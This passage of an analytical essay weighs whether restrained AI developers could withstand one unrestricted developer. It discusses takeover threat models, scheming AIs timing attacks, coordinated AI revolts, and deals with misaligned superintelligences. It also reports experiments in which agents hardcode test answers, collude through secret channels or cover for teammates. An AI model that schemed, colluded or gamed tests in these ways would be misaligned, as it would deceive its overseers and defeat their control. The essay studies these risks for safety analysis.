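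Sabotage of this kind is a serious problem in *AI 2027*, where the defenders rely on the attacker's own technology. Nineteen separate companies would be much harder for the twentieth developer's system to sabotage, provided they did not buy their defenses from that developer.

### Time to adapt

The defenses Buterin wants are part of a broader approach called adaptation. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define it as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability that has already spread to a given extent. They recommend it alongside restrictions on AI, which become less feasible as more developers can build advanced systems. Adaptation also suits the problem of the twentieth developer because it does not need that developer's cooperation.

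In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make resilience the center of their policy. They would put the main defenses where an attacker tries to use an AI system's output. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, but email filters, browser warnings and staff training can still stop the theft. They would also combat biological weapons by screening people who order the materials.

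Narayanan and Kapoor warn that restraint can weaken defenses. If careful developers make their models useless for finding software flaws, people who fix software lose a valuable tool, while determined attackers can train their own models. They also think restricting AI to a few companies would create single points of failure, because one flaw could expose everyone who relied on the same model. Computer worms exploited similar uniformity in the 2000s, when so many people used Microsoft Windows.

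Their essay also gives an example of reckless self-driving car companies losing to a careful one. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively than Waymo and had a worse safety record. Cruise lost its license, fell behind, and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. Waymo became the leader in safety outcomes. This is evidence against the fear that one developer's recklessness will necessarily make the others less careful.

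However, regulators can usually tell which company's car has crashed. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where it is hard to prove what harm a recommendation algorithm has done. TikTok pressured its competitors to rely more on such algorithms, and regulators were slow to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis. If the twentieth developer worked for an army, no outside regulator could take away its license.

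Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, partly because organizations normally test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. An unrestricted developer might skip those steps, and preventing harm would then depend on downstream defenses. They think these defenses would help against misaligned systems, but acknowledge that some resilience measures, such as publishing models openly, could make a superintelligence harder to control.

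In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner considers how much time defenders would have to prepare. The cost of building the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls rapidly. A model that once needed a world-class computing cluster may have an equal that runs on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. Preventing novices from ever getting AI that could help them hack a power grid would therefore require increasingly invasive controls.

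Nuclear weapons are easier to restrict than AI, and even that has been difficult. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that it has involved international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. The rules were at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons required enriched uranium.

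Toner would use the delay before a dangerous ability spreads, which she calls an *adaptation buffer*, to prepare for it. The buffer begins when people can clearly forecast the ability and ends when it is widely available. Suppose forecasters foresee an ability one year before the first model has it, and cheap copies appear two years after that model. The buffer is then three years, so a disease monitoring program that takes four years to build would be finished a year late. Forecasting the danger a year earlier or delaying the cheap copies by a year would give the program enough time, and Toner supports efforts to do both. In 2025, she thought the buffer had already begun for AI that could help novices make known pathogens.

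The nineteen restrained developers benefit most from this buffer if they develop the dangerous ability first. They can then study it, warn governments and use it to build defenses before the twentieth, unrestricted developer catches up. If the twentieth is ahead, forecasts may be their only warning. Toner also limits her argument to people misusing AI. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems trying to take over, or if several new threats arrived within a few years.

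### The first attackers may be the clumsy ones

In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024) predicts that the first AI system to attack humanity will probably be one that overestimates its chances, and that its failure will alert people before a more competent system is ready. The title refers to a well-known video from the online game *World of Warcraft*, in which a player called Leeroy Jenkins charges in alone while his team is carefully planning an attack and gets everyone killed.

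titotal illustrates this with a simulation of a thousand scheming AI systems. Each needs ten years to gather enough resources for a good chance of success, but none of them knows this. Their estimates vary around the right answer with a standard deviation of two years, and each system attacks when its own estimate tells it to. The first attack most often comes after about 3.8 years, far too early to succeed. Waiting for certainty is risky for such a system, since people might discover it or a rival might destroy it.

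The number of schemers matters a great deal. The table applies the same assumptions to smaller groups, treating the systems' errors as independent.

| Scheming systems | Median time of first attack | Chance that none attacks too early |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 50% |
| 3 | 8.4 years | 12.5% |
| 10 | 7 years | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 3.6 years | Practically zero |

If the twentieth developer has the only misaligned system, no less careful scheming system will expose it, and it has a 50% chance of waiting long enough. A million copies of that system would not help much, because they would probably all make the same mistake. titotal acknowledges that warnings will be rare if misaligned systems are rare, but adds that people would then have many well-behaved systems to help them.

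Earlier, weaker systems might still provide a warning. titotal's second simulation releases systems over five years, during which the preparation they need falls from ten years to one and their estimates improve. The median first attack comes after 1.7 years and is 7.6 years premature. The result reverses in a fifty-year version, where the required preparation falls from a hundred years to one, because the early systems are still preparing when a much better one arrives, attacks and wins. Starting at seventy years instead makes the first attack premature again. titotal thinks the reversal unlikely and stresses that the numbers are illustrative.

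Overconfident people could also provide warnings. Far more people would like to rob a bank or seize a small country than conquer the world, and those goals are easier, so titotal expects attackers to achieve them first and frighten everyone else into action. As precedents, titotal cites society's sharp reactions to the September 11 attacks and the Chernobyl nuclear accident.

Carlsmith also expects weaker systems to fail visibly, but he gives three reasons not to rely on these failures as warnings. One is that recognizing a problem does not solve it. If developers punish a system for lying, for example, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect, and so look safer even though its aims have not changed.

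His second reason is that more capable systems should give fewer warning signs, even if they are no better aligned, because they can predict which bids for power people will notice and stop. A run of embarrassing failures followed by several quiet years could mean that developers have fixed the problem or that the systems have become better at hiding it. Safety testing could also reduce warning signs if it removes only the clumsy schemers.

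Finally, some developers may carry on because they doubt the danger or want the profits. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, but emissions remain a problem. This objection is weaker here than it would be against a plan for universal restraint, because governments persuaded by the warning could stop the twentieth developer by force even if it remained unconvinced. But they would need to agree on what they had seen, and some people may see only a minor bug in behaviour that alarms others. The essayist Gwern, discussing the reaction to Microsoft's erratic chatbot Sydney, writes that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation".

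In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that there may be early disasters, but they expect systems much less intelligent than a superintelligence to cause them. titotal answers that defenders should prepare to beat these weaker systems and use each victory to win support for drastic safety measures, so that nobody ever builds a superintelligence. That requires plans for what to do after a failed attack, and almost nobody is working on them, according to the forum post *Preparing for a warning shot*.

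### How long the defenders have

A rough calculation shows what this view needs to assume. In the earlier model, defenders could stop an attack if they had at least *r* × *m* times the attacker's resources, where *r* is the offense-defense balance and *m* is the attacker's capability multiplier. Let *R* be the ratio of the defenders' resources to the attacker's at the start. If the attacker's resources double every *d* months and the defenders' stay constant, the defenders have this long to stop it:

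T = d × log₂(R / (r × m))

Suppose the defenders start with 10,000 times the attacker's resources, need 20 times as much to win, and face an attacker that doubles its resources every month. They have about nine months. These numbers are invented, but they show how much each kind of defense helps:

| Change | Time available |
|---|---|
| None | 9 months |
| Better armor halves *r* | 10 months |
| Defenders have ten times the resources | 12 months |
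| Containment halves the attacker's growth rate | 18 months |
| Attacker's capability *m* also doubles every month | 4.5 months |
| An available attack raises *r* × *m* to 10,000 | None |

The last row poses the most serious problem for this view. If an attacker can immediately launch a fast, irreversible attack that works even against prepared defenders, the restrained actors cannot rely on its slow growth. If no such attack exists, they still have to detect the system, agree on a response and put their defenses in place before the time runs out. They also have to stay close enough to the attacker in capability to keep *m* small.

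The formula counts only resources that the defenders can use. Nineteen developers might own 10,000 times as much computing power as the attacker, but most of it would be useless for defense if they did not trust the AI systems running on it.

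## The view that it depends on whether the defenders have AI they can trust

In Carlsmith's view, the danger depends on whether people, together with the AI they can trust and control, stay competitive with the misaligned systems that somebody deploys. He does not assume that one system pulls far ahead of the others or that AI abilities jump suddenly, and he thinks people may well manage to correct misaligned systems.

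### How people could lose with no AI in charge

Aschenbrenner expected rival powers to stop any AI system from ruling the world. Carlsmith replies that people as a group could still lose power to many AI systems that keep competing with each other indefinitely, just as chimpanzees lost power to humans even though no one person rules the world.

Carlsmith admits that the analogy is loose. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice, so greater intelligence doesn't automatically bring control. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people choose how to train AI systems.

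Carlsmith gives a simpler example in his replies to Aschenbrenner, in which several very powerful AI systems each try to maximize clicks on a different website. They are about equally strong, so none can defeat the rest, but people and the organizations that serve them can't compete with any of them. Carlsmith expects such a world to end up organized around clicks. Adding another click-maximizer would change which website got the clicks but wouldn't make people better off.

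The systems might not have to deceive anyone. Carlsmith imagines superintelligent chimpanzees who do extremely useful work if given the right incentives, but who want food and entertainment for themselves. Some employers would know that the chimpanzees seek power and hire them anyway because they are so profitable, so the chimpanzees could gain a lot of power without hiding what they wanted.

Carlsmith considers people's position tenuous once two conditions hold: nearly all of the most capable AI systems are misaligned and seeking power, and these systems drive most scientific, technological and economic growth. If only one developer in twenty deploys recklessly, neither condition is met unless that developer's system is far ahead of the others or grows enormously. If the other nineteen developers' systems are misaligned too, both conditions could hold without the twentieth system.

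### Trustworthy AI, or some other advantage

People could remain competitive in two ways, which Carlsmith labels A and B in his exchange with Aschenbrenner.

In case A, people can build AI systems that don't seek power in unintended ways and are capable enough to compete with misaligned ones. The nineteen developers would then have powerful AI systems to help them counter the twentieth's.

In case B, people cannot build such systems but have other advantages. They might have narrow AI tools that do one job, such as spotting intruders on a network, without making long-range plans. They might get useful work out of misaligned systems by controlling what those systems can do and gain. They also start out in control of the armies, and they may control the supply of computer hardware.

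Carlsmith would welcome case A but fears it is too hard to reach. The developers would need a method that keeps working as AI systems become more capable, without too high an *alignment tax*, which is the capability, time or money a developer gives up to make a system safe. If a method works only on weaker systems, or needs expensive extra training and tight limits on use, the nineteen could have perfectly loyal systems that lose. Kokotajlo shares this worry and expects the tax to put careful companies too far behind.

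Case B looks temporary to Carlsmith because the misaligned systems would keep improving. A navy that can intercept chip shipments is less useful once a rogue system can do more with fewer chips. Narrow tools may also fall behind systems that can plan and understand their strategic situation. He isn't sure of this, and says it would be a big comfort if planning turned out to give little advantage in science, strategy or persuasion.

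Aschenbrenner is more confident in case B because he expects narrow AI tools to give people plenty of firepower. He also expects capable planners to come well after other highly capable AI, so people would have years of experience and better tools by then. In 2021 he estimated about a 25% chance that such planners would be feasible by 2070.

That gap looks smaller now. By 2026 the leading general-purpose models were working as agents that write code, use tools and carry out tasks on their own, so the defenders' best tools are increasingly the same products they worry about.

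Case B could still be enough if it lasts until somebody reaches case A. Aschenbrenner imagines people responding to a frightening incident by shutting down the rogue system, banning others like it, and using narrower AI to solve the alignment problem during the ban. Carlsmith agrees that weaker systems might help people learn to align stronger ones, and considers this one of the main ways things could go well. But he doubts the ban would happen. The system would have to frighten governments into halting a profitable and militarily important industry worldwide, yet be too weak to win, and he thinks few systems would meet both conditions.

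Others have debated how stable the middle ground is. In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (posting as paulfchristiano, 2019) expected people to align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, he thought they would most likely still have AI that could protect them from other AI for a long while. He reasoned that an AI system trying to falsify what people's cameras show would usually pass through stages where a weaker AI could notice the tampering. He expected this protection to break down eventually, but quite late.

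Carl Shulman replied to Christiano that such intermediate situations are unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would quickly use it to align more AI, and people who had lost the power to fix things would then lose nearly everything. But he could also imagine AI systems taking over the United States and China while Japan kept control of its own AI assistants and robot army, leaving some states run by humans and others by AI. This would not count as a catastrophe in the sense used here as long as the human-run states survived, even though well over a billion people would have lost control to AI.

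The nineteen also need to know whether they can trust their AI. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, commented on Kokotajlo's post that people's ability to evaluate whether an AI is aligned may matter more than their ability to build an aligned human-level AI. Developers who cannot tell might leave an aligned system switched off in an emergency or put a misaligned one in charge of the defense.

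### The same flaw in many systems

Under *correlated misalignment*, many AI systems have the same flaw at once. Carlsmith thinks the obvious source of correlation is whether anyone knows how to build aligned systems. If nobody does, everyone who builds a highly capable planning system will build a misaligned one, whether they are careful or reckless. The nineteen may test more thoroughly and supervise more closely, but they would have no better method for building an aligned system.

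Having many AI companies may not give the defenders AI they can trust. Abram Demski argued in the discussion of Kokotajlo's post that even hundreds of top AI companies would train their systems with similar methods on similar data. One AI's output can also end up in another's training data and make the second behave like the first.

Aschenbrenner finds it implausible that many different kinds of system would fail in the same way from the start and then deceive people together for years. He thinks there would be many chances for one system to slip up or expose another.

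Carlsmith says that his argument does not require this. He thinks it very plausible that many systems would be misaligned at once, and he expects many of those to deceive people, but he does not assume that they would coordinate the deception from the beginning or collaborate at all. He thinks that one AI exposing another would help and that people should try to reward it, but he regards it as another temporary fix.

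A shared flaw could still make many systems turn against people at the same time without having agreed to. Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, describes a world where AI systems write most code, run factories and data centers, and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. If one misbehaves, the others stop it or alert people. Even in the futures Christiano is optimistic about, the AI systems could take over if they all acted together, and people are safe because the systems aren't motivated to do so.

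If the AI systems do want to rebel, each one's best choice depends on what the others do. Christiano compares this to a revolt or a coup. While people are firmly in control, a system that rebels alone will be crushed, so they all behave well. But if each expects the rest to rebel, none has anything to fear from joining in.

The extent of the flaw matters. Suppose each of the twenty developers runs one large fleet of AI systems, and a takeover succeeds only if at least twelve fleets join it.

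- If eight fleets have the flaw, a revolt fails even if all eight take part, so none of them has a reason to start one.
- If all twenty have it, they may all stay quiet or all rebel, depending on what each expects the others to do.
- If people hand over more infrastructure, so that eight fleets are now enough, the eight flawed fleets can win even though nothing about them has changed.

On this account, an unrestricted system that could never take over alone might still set off a takeover by making people's control look weak. Christiano thinks a war could have the same effect, since it makes odd behavior harder to spot and stop. He also describes a cascade in which a few systems misbehave, the world gets stranger, and more systems conclude that it is time to act. Carlsmith similarly suggests that misaligned systems might behave well for a long time after deployment, then stop once other systems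 had done enough damage. If the nineteen developers' systems are trustworthy, they will not join the twentieth's.

Christiano considers these outcomes fairly plausible but not very likely, with a probability in the tens of percent. If the problem is real, he expects researchers to find clear experimental evidence of it in advance. Like Carlsmith, he worries that punishing the small rebellions people catch may leave a system's aims unchanged and teach it that only a very big rebellion is worth attempting.

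### Would misaligned systems fight each other?

In July 2025, commenters under Kokotajlo's post discussed whether people might survive by playing the most powerful AI systems off against one another if all of them were misaligned. Lukas Finnveden thought that several superintelligences, all misaligned, would probably be willing and able to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils.

The commenter GideonF was less sure, and suggested that one of three misaligned systems might do better by siding with humanity, using human resources to defeat the other two, and keeping perhaps 80% of everything instead of a third. Finnveden agreed that his prediction was not certain but doubted that humanity would credibly offer so much.

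Thane Ruthenis objected that people cannot make a real deal with a superintelligence because they can neither enforce it nor check that the other side means to keep it. The system would betray them as soon as they stopped being useful. People might demand tools for verifying its promises, but the superintelligence would supply those tools. Ruthenis expects it to sabotage the tools, perhaps by exploiting errors in software that checks mathematical proofs or predictable mistakes in human thinking.

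Rough arithmetic shows why this objection is serious. Suppose the three systems are certain to win if they cooperate, they would split the gains equally, and a system on the losing side gets nothing. A system that would honor a deal giving it 80% should accept if the alliance with humans has more than about a 42% chance of winning (1/3 ÷ 0.8). A system that plans to cheat and keep everything needs only about a 33% chance. Being able to cheat therefore makes a system more willing to agree but makes its agreement worthless, so humanity might find an ally fairly easily and still lose everything to it.

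Ruthenis's argument applies to superintelligence. Weaker systems might not be able to fool everyone who inspected their promises, and they might need people for longer. Carlsmith expects complicated trading and bargaining between people and misaligned AI systems that are "not-yet-crazy-powerful", with no single AI bloc united against humanity. He told Aschenbrenner that he finds this comforting.

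Carlsmith is much gloomier about sharing power with misaligned systems that people cannot remove. The systems might, for example, have hidden too many backup copies or control dangerous weapons. Some compromise might be possible, but he thinks a system with long-term goals would keep looking for ways to gain more power. Such a compromise would be another form of case B, since it would last only while people remained strong enough to deter the systems from breaking it.

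Tom Davidson drew a more hopeful conclusion from the discussion of Kokotajlo's post. He thinks that if defenses can hold off an attacker a few months ahead, people should feel much better about a world where only one laboratory solves alignment. Alignment would then be a best-shot problem, where one success among the nineteen could protect everybody. He also sees this as a reason not to merge all the AI companies into a single project.

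### How current models treat one another

Researchers have begun to test whether AI models report each other's misconduct or join in. As far as anyone can show, current models are not trying to take over the world, so the researchers are studying habits that might matter later.

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave coding tasks to 420 teams of AI agents. No honest program could pass all five automatic tests, because one of them contradicted the instructions. In one task, the agent had to write a correct leap-year function, but one test wrongly treated 1900 as a leap year. Each team had three agents running the same model, plus a fourth member whose messages the researchers wrote. In 140 teams, this fourth member said it had cheated by writing the expected answer into its code, and claimed that everyone did so. The instructions did not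 ask the other agents to report the cheating.

Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the cheating in 90% to 97% of its final reports to the user, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 87%. The other five models did so in at most 20%. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, never opened the message, so its failure to report the cheating does not show that it was protecting a teammate. Telling half the teams that a human auditor would read their chat made no clear difference to reporting (31% compared with 29%).

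The models also differed in how often they themselves cheated. The two Claude models never did, GPT-5.6 Sol always did, and Gemini 3.6 Flash almost always did. This counts against the idea that similar training must give every developer's systems the same flaws. But the two Claude models, both made by Anthropic, behaved almost identically. If that pattern held for more serious flaws, defenders would gain little protection from running a million copies or several versions of one company's AI, but might gain a lot from adding a second company's AI.

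Some flaws spread through conversation. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 78% of the time when the fourth member of its team said nothing, 98% when that member confessed to cheating, and 45% when that member claimed to have reported the faulty test honestly. Several agents justified their cheating as "the team norm". The defenders' systems could therefore pick up bad behavior from the attacker's even if their training was different, although good behavior can spread too. In 60 teams that mixed models from three companies, cheating rose from 60% with a silent fourth member to 72% after the confession, but the claim of honest reporting didn't reduce it. Ozer and colleagues treat the figures for the mixed teams as only descriptive.

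Informing was easy for these agents because the culprit confessed in plain words and they lost nothing by reporting it. A system planning to seize power would describe its plans more carefully, and wording seems to matter a great deal. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) offered twelve models secret tools that would give them an advantage over other participants, and described the offer in six ways. Models that refused the tools when the advantage was described as unfair accepted them when the wording was neutral. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both showed this pattern, so a Claude model's readiness to report obvious cheating may be a poor guide to its response to a well-disguised proposal.

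*Colosseum* (2026) gave pairs of agents a secret channel without telling them to collude. About 58% of the models showed some sign of collusion in their actions, compared with 79% when the researchers prompted them to. The 58% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it includes any model that gained even a tiny advantage, and random variation alone would put about half the models above zero. AI judges that rated the agents for collusion found a clear increase in only 11% of the unprompted models, against 79% of the prompted ones. Either there was little unprompted collusion or the judges missed most of it.

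It is also unclear how far one kind of misconduct leads to others. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) tested pairs of agents, all running GPT-6-Luna, that had already colluded to get around a rule about verifying work. In 2 of 27 episodes, these pairs accepted work they had been told might be wrong. The same agents had done so in 0 of 29 episodes before colluding, and fresh agents did so in 0 of 27. The misconduct hardly spread, but with so few episodes a modest effect would be easy to miss.

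These results suggest that the nineteen could expect some current models to report a rogue system that revealed itself, but they would have to test each model to find out which ones. None of the experiments involved a system that stood to gain real power by staying quiet.

### When one deployment leads others to drop their limits

The indirect route to catastrophe, in which competition wears down the other developers' restraint, is possible even if everyone understands the danger. Carlsmith thinks nearly all the reasonably cautious actors might one day know that the available systems sometimes seek power in unintended ways, and use them anyway because less cautious rivals did.

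Countries could face the same pressure. In the discussion of Christiano's 2019 post, Wei Dai suggested that some governments might stop AI-run companies from merging, for safety, while others might let one AI run their entire economy to gain an edge. That AI could eventually overpower everyone. In this scenario, one government's choice would defeat the others' restraint, but only after years of visible economic growth.

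Anthropic has openly made its restraint depend on its rivals' progress. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under a new version that took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). The newsletter Transformer covered the change in *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026).

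The reason given in Semafor's headline fits the view that careful developers have to stay competitive. If Anthropic stopped and others carried on, it would soon have no frontier system to study threats or build defenses with. But this argument for the policy assumes that Anthropic's systems are trustworthy, and a developer without adequate safeguards has little basis for believing that. If it continues, it might add another misaligned system.

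If every company pauses only when it has a significant lead, there is also a problem in a close race. Nobody has such a lead, so nobody pauses, even if every company would be willing to pause along with the rest. This resembles Varian's weakest-link model, where each participant matches the lowest effort. Ordinary competition among the nineteen developers is enough to prevent a pause, even without a reckless twentieth.

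Some restraint remains, however. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did this without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Carlsmith expects incidents to produce reactions of this kind, and he notes that people have held back from other technologies, such as human cloning, mainly for ethical reasons. But a two-week pause is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the lead.

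A coordinated slowdown could remove the penalty for going first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI (September 2026), OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said he agreed and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, posted "Dario is right".

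Evaluators could make a joint slowdown easier, though they don't slow anything down by themselves. A company that will pause only if its rivals pause needs a way to check that they have.

Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press (September 2026). On September 29, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's report on the signing (September 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable. Companies that signed can still withdraw, and the accord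 doesn't commit developers that never signed to anything.

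## How large a lead the unrestricted system would need

People usually describe a lead in AI in months, but what counts in a fight is how much more the leading system can do. Converting one into the other requires an assumption about growth. If both sides' capability doubles every *d* months, a lead of *L* months makes the leader more capable by a factor of

m = 2^(L/d)

A developer with a six-month lead has a system about 1.4 times as capable as its rivals' if capability doubles every year, 2.8 times if it doubles every four months, and 64 times if it doubles every month. So people who agree that a reckless developer is six months ahead may still disagree about whether anyone could stop it.

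This *m* is the capability multiplier from the earlier model, where the defenders need *r* × *m* times the attacker's resources and the nineteen have 19 times. The twentieth can therefore beat them only if its lead in months is greater than

L = d × log₂(19 / r)

| Offense-defense balance *r* | Capability doubles every year | Every four months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (favors defense) | 63 months | 21 months | 5 months |
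| 3 | 32 months | 11 months | 2.7 months |
| 10 | 11 months | 3.7 months | 0.9 months |
| More than 19 | No lead needed | No lead needed | No lead needed |

"Capability" here means roughly the useful work a system does per dollar of computing. Nobody has a good way to measure this across all the tasks AI systems do, so the table shows how the assumptions interact and is not a forecast.

### Catching up from behind

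An unrestricted system might also start out much weaker than the defenders but grow faster. Suppose it controls 1% of the world's relevant resources and doubles them every four months, while the defenders control 99% and double theirs every six months. The system's resources double three times a year and the defenders' double twice, so it gains one doubling a year on them. It starts behind by a factor of 99, or about 6.6 doublings, so it would catch up after about 6.6 years.

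An unrestricted system may be able to cause a catastrophe without matching the other developers' systems. If defense takes three times as many resources as attack, the unrestricted system is strong enough after five years. If defense takes fifty times as many, it is strong enough after one year. But even one year is a long time for a rogue system to grow without anybody stopping it.

The 6.6-year figure also assumes that the system's resources grow almost a millionfold and the defenders' almost ten thousandfold. Neither side could plausibly sustain that growth. The example mainly shows that a system that starts small and grows only somewhat faster than everyone else would take over the world slowly. People who fear a quick takeover generally expect it to happen some other way.

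The system could steal resources from the defenders, which would increase its share and reduce theirs. If it immediately seized a tenth of the world's resources this way, it would have 11% to their 89% and would draw level in about three years.

In an interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Vitalik Buterin points out that if every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios of power between them stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens.

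Suppose each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and one developer starts 10% ahead of another. By the time the follower has doubled in size, the leader is 22% ahead. The lead is 83% when the follower has grown fivefold, and when the follower has grown tenfold, the leader is eleven times its size. The usual reason to expect growth like this is that AI systems may take over AI research, so a better system would build its successor sooner.

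Buterin's worst case is a single jump, in which whoever first discovers nanotechnology, or a way to get a hundred times as much out of the same computers, could use it to find all the other improvements before anyone else. In the example above, a hundredfold jump would let the system with 1% of the resources overtake the defenders in a day instead of 6.6 years.

How long a jump in capability would matter depends on how quickly others could reproduce it. A rival can learn a good deal just from finding out that something is possible or seeing roughly how it works.

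### Copying the attacker's strategy

Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) discusses the assumption that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent strategy and gain about as much. This influence is flexible, meaning that its owner can use it for almost any purpose, as with money or computing power.

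The name comes from game theory. In games where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a guaranteed way to win. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same plan, so both would win, which is impossible.

If the assumption holds, actors keep roughly the share of influence they start with. A misaligned system with 5% of the world's resources would end up with about 5% of the influence. That would be a real loss, but people would still control the other 95%, so it would not be a catastrophe in the sense used here.

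The most serious exception is that destroying things may be easier than protecting them. If the twentieth developer's system released a lethal disease, the other nineteen could release one too, but this wouldn't protect anybody. Copying a competitor's strategy works for building a company or designing a better chip, but defending against a weapon requires a different strategy from the attacker's, which may require far more resources.

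A misaligned AI may also not need a habitable world, because computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts rather than the air, food and narrow range of temperatures that people need. It could therefore use, or credibly threaten to use, methods that people could not use without killing themselves. For now, though, the power stations and chip factories that keep AI systems running depend on human workers, so a system that killed those workers before it had machines to replace them would soon stop working.

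The assumption also requires the defenders to have AI that does what they want and is good at it, which was Carlsmith's case A. Wei Dai doubted in the comments that an AI could be both, because an AI that defers to its users has to respect their mistakes, including their failure to understand a complicated strategy. A misaligned rival would not have to defer to users and could exploit those mistakes.

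Christiano replied that people could let the AI choose the strategy. Instead of telling it to start a car company, they could tell it to make money and keep them in control of the company and its profits. Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writing had described much narrower requests, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. He suspected that Christiano relied on narrow requests when arguing that the AI would be safe and on broad ones when arguing that it would be competitive.

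Christiano answered that the narrow requests described only one step in training. The finished AI would learn from an even smarter AI, which would know as much as any misaligned system about which resources were worth having. That answers Dai's objection only if the smarter AI is trustworthy, and making an AI trustworthy is the original problem.

They also disagreed about patience. A misaligned AI may care only about the distant future, while people want to spend some of what they have now. Christiano thought this would give the AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. If people spent half of the nineteen developers' 95% once and the system spent nothing, people would still hold about 90% of what remained. Dai thought even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the future's potential value. The system's advantage would also keep growing if people spent more than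 it did every year.

Christiano himself added that the assumption could also fail if people hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. This is a particular problem when a reckless developer has the best product, because its system could gain influence from willing customers without having to defeat anyone.

Dai suggested treating strategy-stealing as a goal instead of an assumption. Safety researchers would then try to remove the exceptions, for example by making defense easier or obedient AI more competitive. If the exceptions were too hard to remove, Dai thought it would make more sense to try something else, such as getting governments to stop anyone from building misaligned AI.

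### Whether six months is too long

In the comments on Kokotajlo's 2025 post about Buterin, Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson discussed how far behind the defenders could safely be. Kokotajlo thought a six-month lead was probably too big if AI was improving as fast as in *AI 2027*. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier even during the fastest growth, and at least one of them had an aligned AI.

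He doubted that any of them would. He expected the alignment tax to delay a careful company by more than three months, so a company that started level with a reckless rival would fall outside his safe range just by making its system trustworthy.

Davidson replied that building physical infrastructure across the world takes years, and that an AI takeover would too. If so, being six months behind seemed fine to him.

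They seem to be picturing different kinds of growth. A six-month lead is a factor of 64 in software that doubles every month, but a factor of 1.4 in factories and robots that double every year. In the earlier model with *r* = 3, the nineteen would need 192 times the attacker's resources in the first case and about 4 times in the second. They have 19 times, which is enough only in the second case.

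Davidson's reply is strongest if the attacker has to build a lot before it can strike, as in *AI 2027*, although the building there takes only about three months. An attack that needs one laboratory and a few weeks leaves much less time. Slow construction also hurts defenders, because they have to build air filters and disease sensors. If the attacker needs a laboratory and the defenders need to refit every building in the world, slow construction favors the attacker.

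Kokotajlo acknowledged that more time before superintelligence would let people develop and deploy more defenses. But he thought a leader could use its lead without attacking anybody. It could maneuver politically to merge with its rivals, or sell products good enough to put them out of business. By the time anyone realized the system was misaligned, no independent company would be left to build countermeasures. This could happen while the factories were still being built, so slow construction would offer less protection against it.

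The alignment tax can be expressed as a delay and compared with the longest delay the defenders can tolerate. With *r* = 3 and capability doubling every four months, nineteen developers who pool their resources can be up to 11 months behind, so a three-month tax would be well within that limit. If capability doubles every month, the limit falls to 2.7 months, and the same tax would slightly exceed it.

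That calculation assumes that safety work sets careful developers back only once. If it slows their growth instead, the gap keeps widening. For example, if the capability of their systems doubles every five months while the reckless developer's doubles every four, the reckless developer's system is 2.3 times as capable after two years and eight times as capable after five.

It also assumes that all nineteen have AI they can trust. If only one does and the others can't use its system, the defenders' usable resources fall from 19 times the attacker's to the same amount. Any delay would then leave them too weak to stop the attacker, unless the technology favored defense. A single success could protect everyone, as Davidson hopes, only if the company quickly shared its system or its method, including with competitors.

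### How far apart developers were in 2026

The best data on gaps between developers concern *open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. These models let many more people deploy an unrestricted system. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of overall capability. Its previous measurement was three months and 7 points.

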